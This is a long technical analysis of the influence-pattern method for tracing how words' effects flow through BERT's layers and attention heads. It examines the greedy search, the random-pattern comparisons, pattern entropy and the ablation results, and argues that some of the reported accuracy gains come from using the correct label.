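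The two measures can also differ in size. Suppose $y = 2x$ and $q$ equals $y$ until $y$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the derivative of $q$ with respect to $y$ is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the internal influence is 0.5. Conductance also multiplies by 2, the derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$, so it is 1, which equals the actual change in the output.

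Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with internal influence on 100 images, using Inception, a network that recognizes objects. They ranked its filters (groups of units that respond to the same visual feature) by each measure and switched off the highest-ranked ones. Removing an average of 3.7 filters with high conductance was enough to change the network's answer. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the answer for only 5 of the 100 images. Conductance was also more closely correlated with the effect of removing a single filter (0.79, against 0.49 for internal influence).

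A cruder measure, the unit's activation multiplied by its derivative, correlated even more strongly, at 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result because the measure calculates nearly the same thing as switching off one filter at a time. That objection is reasonable, but it also makes correlation with single deletions a poor way to choose between the measures. The number of filters needed to change the answer is a better test, and conductance does much better on it than internal influence, at least in this network.

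Patterns avoid a limitation of conductance. For comparison, Lu and colleagues take the node with the highest conductance in each layer of BERT and connect them. But each node's conductance includes paths that avoid the other chosen nodes. "That" may carry a lot of influence after layer 2 and "guard" a lot after layer 3, with hardly any passing from one to the other. The influence of a pattern containing both nodes includes only what passes through both.

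### Guided pattern refinement

Guided pattern refinement starts with the pattern for all paths and narrows it down one layer at a time. For "author" in the example sentence, the first stage goes as follows:

1. Start with the pattern ["author", $q$], which stands for all 161,051 paths in the embedding-level graph.
2. Form 11 longer patterns by inserting each of the 11 positions after layer 1. Compute the influence of each pattern and keep the largest.
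3. Leave that node in place and try all 11 positions after layer 2, again keeping the pattern with the most influence. Repeat up to layer 5.
4. After layer 6, add the [MASK] position without any comparison, since only that vector leads to the quantity of interest.

If $e^1, \ldots, e^{l-1}$ are the nodes chosen so far, the choice at layer $l$ is

$$e^l = \arg\max_{e \in E^l}\; \mathcal{I}\big(x, [s, e^1, \ldots, e^{l-1}, e, t]\big)$$

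where $E^l$, the guiding set, contains the candidates at that layer. The search computes 5 × 11 = 55 pattern influences and ends with a single path from position to position.

The second stage keeps these positions and determines how the influence gets from each to the next. The candidates are the eight attention heads, plus the skip connection where the path stays at the same word. This stage adds at most 6 × 9 = 54 computations and produces a single path in the attention-level graph.

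According to the published pseudocode, the second stage scores the candidates in each layer with the earlier positions fixed, but without fixing the heads in earlier layers or the positions in later layers. The choice of a head in layer 4 therefore doesn't depend on which head the search chose in layer 3. Two heads could each be the best in their own layer but have little influence in combination.

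Lu and colleagues keep one node per layer. They note that this retained a reasonable share of the influence in their tasks and that including more nodes would be easy. To explain a whole sentence, they run the search separately for each word and collect the resulting patterns.

#### Words that push towards the wrong answer

In the first stage, the influences of the 11 candidates at each layer add up to the influence of the current pattern. If "author" has a positive influence overall, at least one candidate at each layer must therefore be positive, and the search chooses the largest. An attractor such as "guards" has an overall influence that favours the wrong verb, so choosing the largest value would miss the paths that carry most of that influence. Lu and colleagues therefore check the sign of the word's distributional influence first. If it is negative, they reverse the quantity of interest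 and look for the path that pushes most strongly towards the wrong verb.

Each word therefore gets only one pattern, in the direction of its overall effect. If a word has one strong path towards "is" and a slightly stronger one towards "are", the search at best returns the second, and the first doesn't appear in the explanation.

#### [MASK] as the neutral input

One advantage of using [MASK] as the baseline instead of a vector of zeros is that BERT was trained on sentences containing [MASK]. The verb position already contains [MASK], so its distance from the baseline is zero and it receives no share of the influence itself, although influence from other words can pass through it.

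[MASK] may carry some information, although Lu and colleagues call it "a word with no information". BERT treats it as a gap to fill, and the rest of the sentence may make a singular or a plural noun more likely there. If BERT already favours a singular noun in "the [MASK] that the guard likes", the word "author" will seem to contribute less than "authors". The number-neutral baseline that Lu and colleagues used for the LSTM would suit the agreement sentences better, but it doesn't work for every kind of word. The BERT study also covers film reviews, where the contrast is between positive and negative.

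#### Running time

On one Titan V graphics card, the search took about half a minute per sentence for the grammatical tasks and about a minute for the film reviews, with the 50 points of the average processed as one batch. Lu and colleagues report a total of about a day, but six grammatical subtasks with 1,000 sentences each would take 50 hours at half a minute per sentence. Either total is a manageable amount of computing for a model of this size.

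### How the search can miss the strongest path

A greedy search makes the best choice at each step and never goes back. Here is a small graph where this fails. The source $s$ leads to $a_1$ and $a_2$, each of these leads to $b_1$ and $b_2$, and both of those lead to the target $t$. All edges from $s$ and into $t$ have a derivative of 1, so the influence of a path equals the derivative on its middle edge:

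| | to $b_1$ | to $b_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| from $a_1$ | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| from $a_2$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The search first compares the patterns $[s, a_1, t]$ and $[s, a_2, t]$, which have influences of 1 and 2, and chooses $a_2$. It then compares the two paths through $a_2$, which have influences of 1.5 and 0.5, and chooses the stronger one, through $b_1$. The strongest path overall runs through $a_1$ and $b_1$ and has an influence of 4. The search rejects it at the first step because the other path through $a_1$ has an influence of −3, which reduces the total for $a_1$ to 1.

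This can also happen without cancellation. If we change the first row to 4 and 0 and the second to 3 and 3, no path is negative, and the sums are 4 and 6. The search again chooses $a_2$, because its two paths add up to more than the strongest path, and ends at 3 rather than 4.

Choosing the node with the highest conductance in each layer would not help in the original graph. The conductances are 1 for $a_1$, 2 for $a_2$, 5.5 for $b_1$ and −2.5 for $b_2$, so this method would also select $a_2$ and $b_1$. A greedy search backwards from the target would do better here, since it would start with $b_1$ and then choose $a_1$, because 4 is greater than 1.5. But if we swap the roles of the two layers, the backward search fails and the forward search succeeds.

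In BERT, the search makes five such choices of position before choosing heads. At least in the lower layers, each choice depends on sums over thousands of paths. The first choice involves the most paths per candidate ($11^4 = 14{,}641$), and no later step can correct it.

### The comparison with random patterns

To justify the search, Lu and colleagues compared 100 of the patterns it had found for single words with 1,000 random alternatives each. They did this for agreement sentences, like the one about the author, and for film reviews. In the agreement sentences, a first-stage pattern beat 999.96 of the 1,000 alternatives on average, and a second-stage pattern beat all 1,000. In the film reviews, patterns from both stages beat every alternative.

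The search is clearly far better than chance, but this doesn't show that it finds the best path. If it had returned the 100th-best of the 161,051 paths in the embedding-level graph, a random sample of 1,000 paths would still contain none of the 99 better ones about 54% of the time. In the toy graph too, the search's answer of 1.5 beats two of the three alternatives but not the third.

The average of 999.96 suggests that the search misses some stronger paths. Over 100 words, it means that the extracted patterns failed to beat four of the 100,000 random ones. Unless these were ties, the search missed the strongest path for at least one word. If the random patterns were an even sample of all paths, there would be about six stronger paths per word on average, though this is a very rough estimate from so few cases.

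For the second stage, finding zero stronger paths out of 100,000 leaves more room for error than the first-stage result, even though it sounds better, because there are so many more paths. About $4.5 \times 10^{10}$ paths start from one word, so the result is compatible with more than a million stronger paths per word.

Lu and colleagues also report significance levels of $p = 2 \times 10^{-10}$ for the first stage in the agreement sentences and $p = 0$ for the second. Both figures depend on the influences of random patterns being normally distributed, which seems doubtful for products of many derivatives. In the longest LSTM sentences, the primary path had more than a thousand times an even share of the influence. Extreme values are much more common in such a lopsided distribution than a normal curve would predict.

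A better check would be to evaluate every path from a word in the embedding-level graph. There are few enough that this would take perhaps a day per word at the speed of the greedy search. Doing this for a few dozen words would show how often the first stage finds the strongest path, and how much weaker its path is when it doesn't. One could also run the search on the LSTM and compare the result with the known ranking.

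### Why dynamic programming doesn't solve the problem

Dynamic programming solves many path problems exactly and quickly. It works through the graph one layer at a time and keeps only the best route to each node. It can discard the others when the rest of the path would affect every route to that node equally, as it does when each edge has one positive number and a path's value is the product of those numbers.

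Averaging over inputs breaks the rule, as Lu and colleagues point out. Suppose that there are just two points in the average, and that two routes, A and B, lead from the source to a node $m$. One edge leads on from $m$ to the target:

| | At point 1 | At point 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A to $m$ | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Route B to $m$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge from $m$ to the target | 0 | 4 | 2 |
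| Whole path through A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole path through B | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Route A looks better up to $m$, so dynamic programming would keep A and discard B. But A is strong only at the point where the rest of the path has no influence, so the whole path through A has none. Which route to keep depends on the rest of the path.

Lu and colleagues add that dynamic programming would work for simple gradients, which use a single input instead of an average. This is true only if the nodes are single numbers. The same difficulty arises when the nodes are vectors, as the table shows if its two columns stand for two numbers in the vector at $m$ instead of two points in an average. Route A changes only the first number, and the target depends only on the second. Multiplying and adding gives 0 for A and 4 for B, although A has the larger effect on the vector as a whole.

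*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* avoids both obstacles by taking one input at a time and treating every number as its own node. An exact search can then find the strongest path, but this path runs through individual numbers inside the vectors and may differ from the strongest path through whole word positions.

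## What the patterns show in particular sentences and across a task

Lu and colleagues drew the extracted paths for a handful of sentences. In each drawing, bars show the influence of every word, and lines follow selected words upward through the layers. Dashed lines mark skip connections, and solid lines are labeled with the number of an attention head. The drawings are meant for exploration, not as a test of the method, so we should treat them as a source of hypotheses. Later experiments on BERT are relevant to several of these hypotheses.

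### The subject's route

In both "the farmers that the assistant loves [MASK] old" and "the farmer that the assistants love [MASK] old", the subject pushes the 6-layer BERT towards the correct verb, while the other noun pushes it towards the wrong one. The subject's path stays at its own position for the first five layers, going through the skip connection each time. In the last layer, it goes through attention head 5 to [MASK].

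Part of this follows from BERT's design, since the path needs an attention head to reach [MASK]. If it moves only once and otherwise uses skip connections, it can move in any of six layers through any of eight heads, which gives 48 such paths among the roughly $4.5 \times 10^{10}$ that start at the subject. But the design doesn't require the search to end at one of these 48, or at one that moves as late as possible.

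For comparison, Lu and colleagues also traced paths by following the largest attention weights. These paths couldn't separate the words that favour the correct verb from those that favour the wrong one, because a softmax produces only positive weights and the product of positive weights is always positive.

Lu and colleagues conclude from the subject's path that number information "flows directly to the output". This conclusion goes further than their measurement, which covers one path per word. In sentences of this type, the extracted attention-level paths carry only about a fifth of the positive influence on average, and the rest flows through other paths.

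There is good independent evidence that the number stays at the subject for a long time. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, changed BERT-base's vectors directly and checked whether it then chose the wrong verb. They first trained a simple classifier to tell singular subjects from plural ones by their vectors at a given layer. The classifier's weights give a direction $b^{(1)}$ in the 768-dimensional space. Removing that direction and training again gives a second one, and so on up to eight. They then pushed the vector $h$ to the opposite side along all eight:

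$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{8} \lambda_j\, b^{(j)}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the component of $h$ along direction $b^{(j)}$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes these components, and setting $\alpha = 2$ reverses their signs. The effects were strongest with $\alpha = 5$, which turns each $\lambda_j$ into $-4\lambda_j$.

Hao and Linzen's sentences include "the author that the teachers admire is happy", which has the same structure as the farmer sentences. In sentences like this, changing the vector at the subject alone, in any layer from the input up to layer 6, brought accuracy close to zero, as did changing the vectors at all positions. They place the subject's grammatical number at the subject's position until about layer 9. In layer 12, it was at [MASK], where the same kind of change cut accuracy to 7.6%.

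So in BERT-base too, information about grammatical number stays at the subject until the later layers, though it moves before the last one. The experiment doesn't identify the attention head that moves it. The overall results also held in 25 other BERT-base models trained from different random starting points, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

The result is different when the sentence contains a second clue to the subject's number, as in "the author that admires the teachers is happy", where the verb "admires" is also singular. Changing the vector at "author", alone or together with the one at "admires", had no effect on accuracy. At layer 8, Hao and Linzen had to change the vectors at every position to reverse BERT's choice, so by then information about the subject's number had spread across the sentence.

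Natural text has many such clues, and the direct route seems less important there. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT-base on the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues. Erasing the number from the subject's vector reduced accuracy only in the first eight layers, while erasing it at the masked verb did so only after layer 9. Blocking attention from [MASK] to the subject over ranges of layers lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Blocking attention from all words to the subject lowered it by up to 40, with the largest drop for layers 2 to 8.

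Lasri and colleagues conclude that in these sentences most of the information reaches the verb through other words rather than directly. But the small drop could also mean that the other words stand in for the direct route when it is blocked, as the backup units did in the LSTM. Either way, "directly" fairly describes the farmer sentences but shouldn't be extended to English text in general.

### Two routes for "that"

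In the farmer sentence with a singular subject, "that" takes the same path as the subject, through skip connections and then head 5 to [MASK]. In the one with a plural subject, its path first goes to the subject's position through head 1 in the second-to-last layer.

Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the two uses of "that". It can be a singular pronoun, as in "that is old", or mark the start of a clause, as it does in both sentences here. They suggest that BERT falls back on the pronoun use when the subject is singular, since this gives the right answer anyway. When the subject is plural, "that" would be a marker that helps BERT find the subject and ignore the other noun.

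The two sentences can't establish this explanation, though it is attractive. They differ in the number of the subject, the number of the second noun and the form of the clause's verb, and any of these could have changed the path. Testing the explanation would require at least "the farmer that the assistant loves" and "the farmers that the assistants love" as well. Lu and colleagues' data includes such sentences.

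Another possible explanation doesn't involve a pronoun. The influence of "that" is measured against [MASK], so it reflects what changes when "that" replaces [MASK]. In "the farmer [MASK] the assistants", the masked word could also be "and", which would make the subject plural. "That" rules this out and so favours "is". After "the farmers", the verb is plural with either word, so "that" has less effect on the choice. This explanation predicts that "that" matters more after a singular subject, but it doesn't explain why the path should use head 5.

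Replacing "that" with "who" would help test the pronoun explanation. "Who" marks a clause just as well and rules out "and", but it doesn't mean "that one". If "who" had the same influence along the same route, the pronoun explanation would fail. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues report that "across" also acts as an attractor. Since "across" is never a pronoun, this hints that the explanation is wrong.

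English also allows "that" to be left out, as in "the farmer the assistants love". Goldberg tested sentences of both kinds. BERT-base was right 89% of the time with "that" and 86% without it, and BERT-large 85% and 81%. People also did slightly better with "that", at 85% compared with 82% without it. These figures don't separate singular from plural subjects, so they can't show whether BERT treats "that" as a pronoun or as a clause marker. The pronoun explanation predicts that omitting "that" should hurt mainly when the subject is singular, whereas a clause marker should help with both.

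The drawings also show less influence for "farmer" than for "farmers", especially relative to the second noun. The difference may come from the [MASK] baseline rather than from the word, if BERT predicts a singular noun in the subject's place.

### "Love", "hate" and "like"

Next, Lu and colleagues changed only the verb of the clause, in sentences with a singular subject and a plural second noun such as "the farmer that the assistants love [MASK] old". The results for the 6-layer BERT were:

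| Verb in the clause | Accuracy | Influence of the verb |
|---|---|---|
| love | 1.00 | large, comparable to that of a noun |
| hate | .99 | large, comparable to that of a noun |
| like | .82 | smaller, along a less concentrated path |

"Love" and "hate" also work as nouns that take "is". Lu and colleagues therefore suggest that BERT treats them partly as singular nouns and so picks the right verb for the wrong reason.

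The 17-point difference in accuracy is probably real. The task has 1,000 sentences split evenly among four combinations of singular and plural, so 250 are of this type, and each verb has perhaps 80 of them or fewer. The difference is far larger than one would expect by chance from samples of that size. The influences in the table, however, come from one drawing per verb.

Lu and colleagues could test the noun explanation with sentences they already have. In "the farmers that the assistants love [MASK] old", a noun-like "love" should still push BERT towards "is", which is now wrong, so the advantage of "love" over "like" should become a disadvantage. This wouldn't show up in the accuracy, because the 6-layer BERT makes no errors when both nouns are plural, but it should show up in the verb's influence and in the gap between the two scores. They could also test verbs that are never nouns, such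 as "adore". If "adore" did as well as "love", the noun explanation would be wrong.

It's also possible that "like" is the exception. It is very often a preposition, so "the assistants like" could begin a comparison instead of ending a clause. BERT might then fail to track the clause, even if the noun uses of "love" and "hate" have no effect.

More generally, the verb is right next to the gap, and BERT is sensitive to whatever word is there. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word at a time with a random word of the same category and number. In sentences with an attractor, replacing words close to the masked verb generally lowered accuracy the most, even when those words were verbs from another clause. Replacing the subject made little difference. When they replaced all the words, which leaves a grammatical but meaningless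 sentence, BERT-base's accuracy fell close to chance in most structures with an attractor, including the one in the farmer sentences.

They take this as evidence that BERT relies partly on habits tied to particular words. If so, accuracy should vary from verb to verb, whether or not the verbs double as nouns. This seems to me the safer reading of the three accuracies, but it is vaguer because it doesn't predict which verbs will have high accuracy.

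### "Not good" and "not bad"

For film reviews, Lu and colleagues compared two short inputs, "not good." and "not bad.", both of which BERT-base classified correctly after fine-tuning. In "not good", "not" pushed much more strongly towards the negative label than "good" did, and the paths of the two words didn't meet inside the network. In "not bad", "not" pushed against the correct, positive label, while "bad" pushed strongly in favour of it. The path of "bad" also met "not" in an internal layer.

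"Not" pushed the prediction towards the negative label both times. Lu and colleagues suggest that BERT treats "not" as a negative word by default and uses it to reverse the meaning only if a negative adjective follows.

The paths can't really show that "not" and "good" fail to interact, because the search keeps only one path per word and the two words may well meet on weaker ones. And the influence of a word is harder to interpret when its effect depends on another word. Suppose a model gave these scores, where positive numbers favour the positive label:

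| | Second word hidden | Second word "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| First word hidden | 0 | −1 |
| First word "not" | −4 | 1 |

If $n$ and $b$ run from 0 (hidden) to 1 (present), the simplest function with these values is

$$q = -4n - b + 6nb$$

On the straight line from the baseline, $n$ and $b$ both equal $a$. The derivative with respect to $n$ is $-4 + 6a$, which averages −1, and the derivative with respect to $b$ is $-1 + 6a$, which averages 2. "Not" therefore has negative influence and "bad" has positive influence, as in BERT. Yet adding "not" to "bad" raises the score from −1 to 1, as a negation should. The large joint effect, $6nb$, depends on both words, and averaging along the straight line assigns half of it to each.

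In this toy model, "not" is negative by default, since its score alone is −4. That part of Lu and colleagues' explanation may well be right. But the model can still use "not" as a negation in that sentence when the word's influence is negative, and a positive influence for "bad" doesn't mean the model treats "bad" as a compliment.

The direct test is to run BERT on the four inputs in the table, compare the scores, and repeat this for "good" and a few dozen other adjectives. A large joint effect for negative adjectives and a small one for positive adjectives would support the explanation much better than two drawings can.

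### Pattern entropy

Lu and colleagues list as a limitation that their findings from single sentences "would benefit from more quantitative analysis to support more general claims", and they call what they have so far "speculations". Their first step toward such analysis is pattern entropy, which measures how much the extracted paths vary from one sentence to the next within a task.

The sentences have to come from a fixed template, so that the same node means the same thing in each of them. For every node $n$ in the graph $G$, we count how many of the $K$ sentences have a pattern that includes it. This gives a proportion $p_n$, and the entropy of that proportion is averaged over all nodes:

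$$\hat{H}(\pi, G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{n \in G} H(p_n) \qquad\quad p_n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}(n \in \pi_k)$$

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the pattern for sentence $k$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the node is in $\pi_k$ and 0 if not. A node that appears in every sentence's pattern or in none scores 0. A node in half of the patterns scores 1 bit, the maximum, and one in nine out of ten scores about 0.47.

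For example, in a layer with 11 positions, the subject's path might go through the subject's own position in nine of ten sentences and through "that" in the tenth. Those two nodes would each score 0.47 and the other nine would score 0, so the layer's average would be about 0.09. If the path were spread evenly over all 11 positions, the average would be 0.44, which is the maximum for one path because it visits only one position per layer.

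Pattern entropy measures how much the patterns vary between sentences, while the entropy in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* measures how influence is divided among the paths within one sentence.

#### Positions in the template

Lu and colleagues first compared the ten positions of the farmer template, leaving out [MASK]. Positions with more influence tended to have lower entropy, with a correlation of −.59. The subject had high influence and a stable path, while [CLS] and the full stop had little influence and variable paths. The second noun was an exception, with high influence and high entropy.

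The correlation narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance ($p < .08$). A mundane explanation for it is that when a word has almost no influence, all its paths are close to zero, and tiny differences between sentences decide which path ranks highest. The search will then return a different path each time, regardless of how BERT uses the word.

Lu and colleagues add that paths based on attention weights don't show the relation, but the correlation for those paths was −.47, and ten points are too few to distinguish −.47 from −.59.

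#### Six subtasks

The second comparison is between whole subtasks. Four test subject-verb agreement, each with a different structure between or around the subject and the verb. The other two test reflexive pronouns such as "himself", which must match an earlier noun in number or gender. Across the six subtasks, Lu and colleagues found a correlation of −.92 ($p < .02$) between pattern entropy and the average gap between the correct and incorrect scores. For the attention-based paths, the correlation was .09. They conclude that the more consistently BERT locates the helpful words, the better it does at the task.

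The correlation of −.92 is based on only six points, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about −.43 to −.99. That interval also assumes the points are independent, but they fall into two families. BERT's accuracy was between 96% and 100% on the four agreement subtasks, but only 83% and 73% on the two with pronouns. Much of the correlation could come from a single difference between verbs and pronouns, in which case there are effectively only two independent points.

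The measure could also produce the result by itself, because the patterns in this comparison include only words that favour the correct answer. In the agreement templates with a second noun, that noun usually helps when it matches the subject and hurts when it doesn't, so its path is in the pattern for some sentences and missing for others. This raises the entropy even if the path never changes.

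The other problem is that, by completeness, words tend to have more influence in subtasks with a larger score gap. We have just seen that words with more influence have more stable paths, perhaps for trivial reasons. The correlation across subtasks might therefore mostly reflect the correlation across positions.

Analyzing a single subtask would be more informative, since it has 1,000 sentences instead of six data points. One could measure how far the subject's path in each sentence departs from the usual one. Then, among sentences where the subject has about the same influence, one could check whether BERT makes more errors when the path departs further.

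## Tests that keep only the pattern and delete the rest

Lu and colleagues tested whether BERT could work with the patterns alone by deleting everything outside them and checking whether it still gave the right answer. The drawings and entropy figures can't show this, because they only describe the paths that the search returns. Lu and colleagues call the test a sanity check, but it is also the main evidence for their claim that patterns account for BERT's performance better than earlier methods do.

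### Seven tasks and the deletion procedure

Six of the tasks use sentences built from fixed templates. Each has 1,000 sentences, divided evenly among the combinations of singular and plural (or masculine and feminine) nouns, and the 6-layer BERT chooses between two words for the gap:

| Task | Example | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Object clause | the author that the guard likes [MASK] young | is / are |
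| Subject clause | the author that likes the guard [MASK] young | is / are |
| Sentence complement | the mechanic said the author [MASK] young | is / are |
| Prepositional phrase | the author next to the guard [MASK] young | is / are |
| Reflexive, number | the author that the guard likes hurt [MASK] | himself / themselves |
| Reflexive, gender | some wizard who can dress our man can clean [MASK] | himself / herself |

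The seventh task, sentiment classification, uses 220 short examples from a standard set of film reviews and the 12-layer BERT-base, fine-tuned to label them positive or negative.

The test runs separately on each sentence:

1. Find the influence pattern of every word. Keep the patterns of words that favour the correct answer overall, and pool their nodes into one set.
2. At each layer, leave the vectors in this set as they are and replace all the others with zeros.
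3. Pass the mixture of vectors and zeros to the next layer, which uses BERT's original parameters. Repeat up to the last layer.
4. Check whether the correct answer still scores higher than the wrong one.

Ablated accuracy is the proportion of sentences that pass. Each layer recomputes the kept vectors from what remains below it, so their values can differ from the original ones.

### Results for word positions

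For comparison, Lu and colleagues kept the same number of nodes but chose them in other ways: by conductance, by internal influence, by attention weights or at random. These are the ablated accuracies in the embedding-level graph, where each node is a whole word position:

| Task | Full BERT | Influence patterns | Conductance | Internal influence | Attention weights | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
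| Object clause | .96 | .96 | .93 | .66 | .61 | .55 |
| Subject clause | 1.00 | .99 | .91 | .71 | .55 | .60 |
| Sentence complement | 1.00 | 1.00 | .88 | .50 | .49 | .55 |
| Prepositional phrase | 1.00 | .96 | .90 | .56 | .63 | .55 |
| Reflexive, number | .83 | .98 | .71 | .68 | .56 | .55 |
| Reflexive, gender | .73 | .99 | .95 | .50 | .65 | .56 |
| Sentiment | .92 | .97 | .94 | .49 | .47 | .52 |
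| Mean | .92 | .98 | .89 | .59 | .57 | .55 |

Influence patterns come first in every row of the table. Lu and colleagues report an average improvement of 74% over attention-based methods and 25% over "layer-based" methods (conductance and internal influence). The first figure roughly matches the table. The second obscures how much the two older methods differ, since the improvement is about 67% over internal influence but only 10% over conductance. Much of that 10% comes from the number reflexives, where conductance drops to .71. On the other six tasks, influence patterns lead conductance by an average of 6 percentage points.

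A close result is expected because conductance and pattern influence are closely related and probably select many of the same nodes. Pattern influence's remaining lead is some evidence that choosing nodes on one path helps. That evidence is weakest for sentiment, where the 3-point lead amounts to six or seven reviews.

### Results for attention heads and skip connections

Lu and colleagues repeated the test in the attention-level graph, where the set also specifies which attention heads and skip connections to keep. They then tried a variant in which they replaced every skip connection in the set with all the attention heads at the same place:

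| Task | Full BERT | Influence patterns | Heads in place of skip connections | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object clause | .96 | .70 | .50 | .50 |
| Subject clause | 1.00 | .62 | .58 | .50 |
| Sentence complement | 1.00 | .56 | .54 | .50 |
| Prepositional phrase | 1.00 | .65 | .52 | .50 |
| Reflexive, number | .83 | .78 | .55 | .50 |
| Reflexive, gender | .73 | .89 | .50 | .50 |
| Sentiment | .92 | .86 | .48 | .49 |

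The patterns do much worse in these tests. Lu and colleagues' statement that "the model shows no significant performance drop" without the information outside the pattern is true only of word positions. On the four agreement tasks, the attention-level patterns recover 12% to 43% of the gap between guessing and the full model. This may be because a head needs a query from the position it updates as well as a value from the subject, and the vector that supplies the query doesn't have to be on any extracted path.

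Replacing the skip connections with heads lowered accuracy to between .48 and .58, even though the model now had more nodes. Lu and colleagues conclude that skip connections relay important information that the attention block can't replace. Drops of 23 to 39 points for the reflexives and for sentiment support this. For sentence complements, accuracy fell only from .56 to .54, which is within the range of chance for 1,000 sentences, so that result is almost no evidence about skip connections.

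The replacement is also a drastic change. BERT's feed-forward networks learned to process the sum of the attention output and the skip connection, so without the skip connection they receive something quite unlike their usual input. The test shows that BERT, as trained, needs its skip connections, but not how much of the information about number or sentiment those connections carry.

### Concentration and path share

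Lu and colleagues use two measures to show that the patterns are sparse. Concentration is the influence of a word's extracted pattern divided by the word's total influence. Path share is the number of paths in the kept patterns divided by the number in the whole graph.

In the six grammar tasks, one path through word positions had a concentration of .22 to .33 for helpful words and .23 to .38 for words that favoured the wrong answer. These values are high for one path, given that more than 100,000 start from the same word. In the finer graph, which also specifies attention heads and skip connections, the range for helpful words was .14 to .21. For sentiment, the concentration was only .07 for helpful words and .05 for the others, and it fell to .01 in the finer graph.

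Lu and colleagues suggest that the values are low because the sentiment model is larger and because sentiment may be more diffuse than grammar. Depth alone may explain most of the difference. If a path retains 80% of the influence at each layer, it keeps $0.8^{6} \approx .26$ after six layers and $0.8^{12} \approx .07$ after twelve, close to the reported values for grammar and sentiment.

The path shares are harder to interpret. They range from .01 to .09 for word positions. If the patterns contained one path per word, ten words would give ten paths out of a million, a share of .00001. The published shares are over a thousand times larger, so they seem to count every path that one can assemble from the kept nodes. We can then estimate how many nodes Lu and colleagues kept. If they kept a fraction $k$ of the positions in each of six layers, the path share is about $k^6$, and a share of .06,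 as in the object-clause task, gives

$$k \approx 0.06^{1/6} \approx 0.63$$

The same calculation gives roughly one half to two thirds for all seven tasks. A pattern can therefore contain a small share of the paths and still keep most of the network's word positions. The test on word positions deletes perhaps a third to a half of the vectors in each layer, which makes the accuracy of .98 less surprising. In the attention-level graph, where accuracy is much lower, the shares are tiny, about one or two millionths in the grammar tasks.

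This estimate also shows a weakness in the random comparison. When a random 63% of positions is kept in each layer, the subject's own position survives in all five inner layers only about 10% of the time ($0.63^5$), so most random sets cut the subject's straight route. A fairer comparison would keep or delete each word's position in all layers together. The subject's position would then survive 63% of the time, and the random sets would probably score well above .55.

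### Why the kept model beats BERT

The model that keeps only the pattern is more accurate than BERT itself on three tasks: .98 against .83 for number reflexives, .99 against .73 for gender reflexives, and .97 against .92 for sentiment. The higher accuracy is useful if the aim is a better model, but it is a problem for an explanation of BERT, which should also account for the cases where BERT is wrong.

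The improvement probably comes from step 1. Only words that favour the correct answer contribute patterns, so deciding what to delete requires knowing that answer. The test usually keeps the pattern from a second noun that matches the subject and deletes the pattern from an attractor.

To see how much this can raise accuracy, imagine a model that adds up one number per word and answers correctly if the sum is positive. If the numbers for a sentence are 2, −3 and 0.5, the sum is −0.5 and the model is wrong. Deleting the negative number raises the sum to 2.5, so the model is right. This would work even if a coin toss decided the sign of each number. With ten words, at least one number would be positive in 99.9% of sentences, so deleting the negative ones would raise accuracy from 50% to almost 100%.

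Using the correct answer doesn't guarantee success, because BERT doesn't simply add up the effects of individual words. Internal influence also uses the correct-minus-wrong score, yet it reaches only .59. Still, using the correct answer could explain part of the advantage over attention weights, which don't use it.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, studied the same problem in methods that select parts of an input. Let $F(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of label $y$ given all the features $x$, and let $x_S$ be the features that a method keeps. They prove that if the method may look at the true label, it is possible to have

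$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x_S)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x)\big]$$

so that part of the evidence predicts the label better than all of it. This happens because the method drops the features that count against the label. In their example, a hospital patient has a 55% chance of readmission, but leaving out the word "denies" from "denies chest pain" could make it look like 80%. They also prove that a method which sees only $x$ can't produce this inequality, since a selection from the input contains no more information than the input.

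The second result is about ideal predictions, and BERT's aren't ideal. Removing a harmful part of an imperfect model can improve it without any leakage. The LSTM improved this way in the compression test, where Lu and colleagues removed the same path from every sentence without using the answer. So beating the full model doesn't by itself prove leakage. In the BERT test, though, the choice of which nodes to delete depends on the answer to each sentence.

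Choosing the words that favour BERT's *predicted* answer wouldn't fully solve the problem. Jethani and colleagues show that this can still make the prediction look more certain than it is. In the adding model above, those words would reproduce every prediction, again without showing how the numbers arose.

#### Scoring against BERT's own answers

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) propose addressing the missing half of the test by comparing a kept model with the full model's choices and reporting its successes and errors separately. They study circuits, which are small sets of components that are supposed to explain how a model does a task. Their main example is GPT-2 small, an early text generator, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary".

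With everything outside the circuit replaced by average values, the four circuits tested matched GPT-2 on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts GPT-2 got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong. One of these circuits reproduced 15.2% of the errors, although it scored .956 on the usual measure, where 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's average preference for the right name.

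We can apply part of this to BERT without running anything. BERT gets 27% of the gender sentences wrong, and the kept model about 1%. Even if BERT also made every error the kept model makes, the kept model would reproduce only about 4% of BERT's errors. By the same calculation, it would reproduce at most about 12% for number reflexives and 38% for sentiment. The two models differ most on sentences with a masculine subject followed by a feminine noun. BERT is right on only 32% of these, and the kept model must give the opposite answer to BERT on well over half of them.

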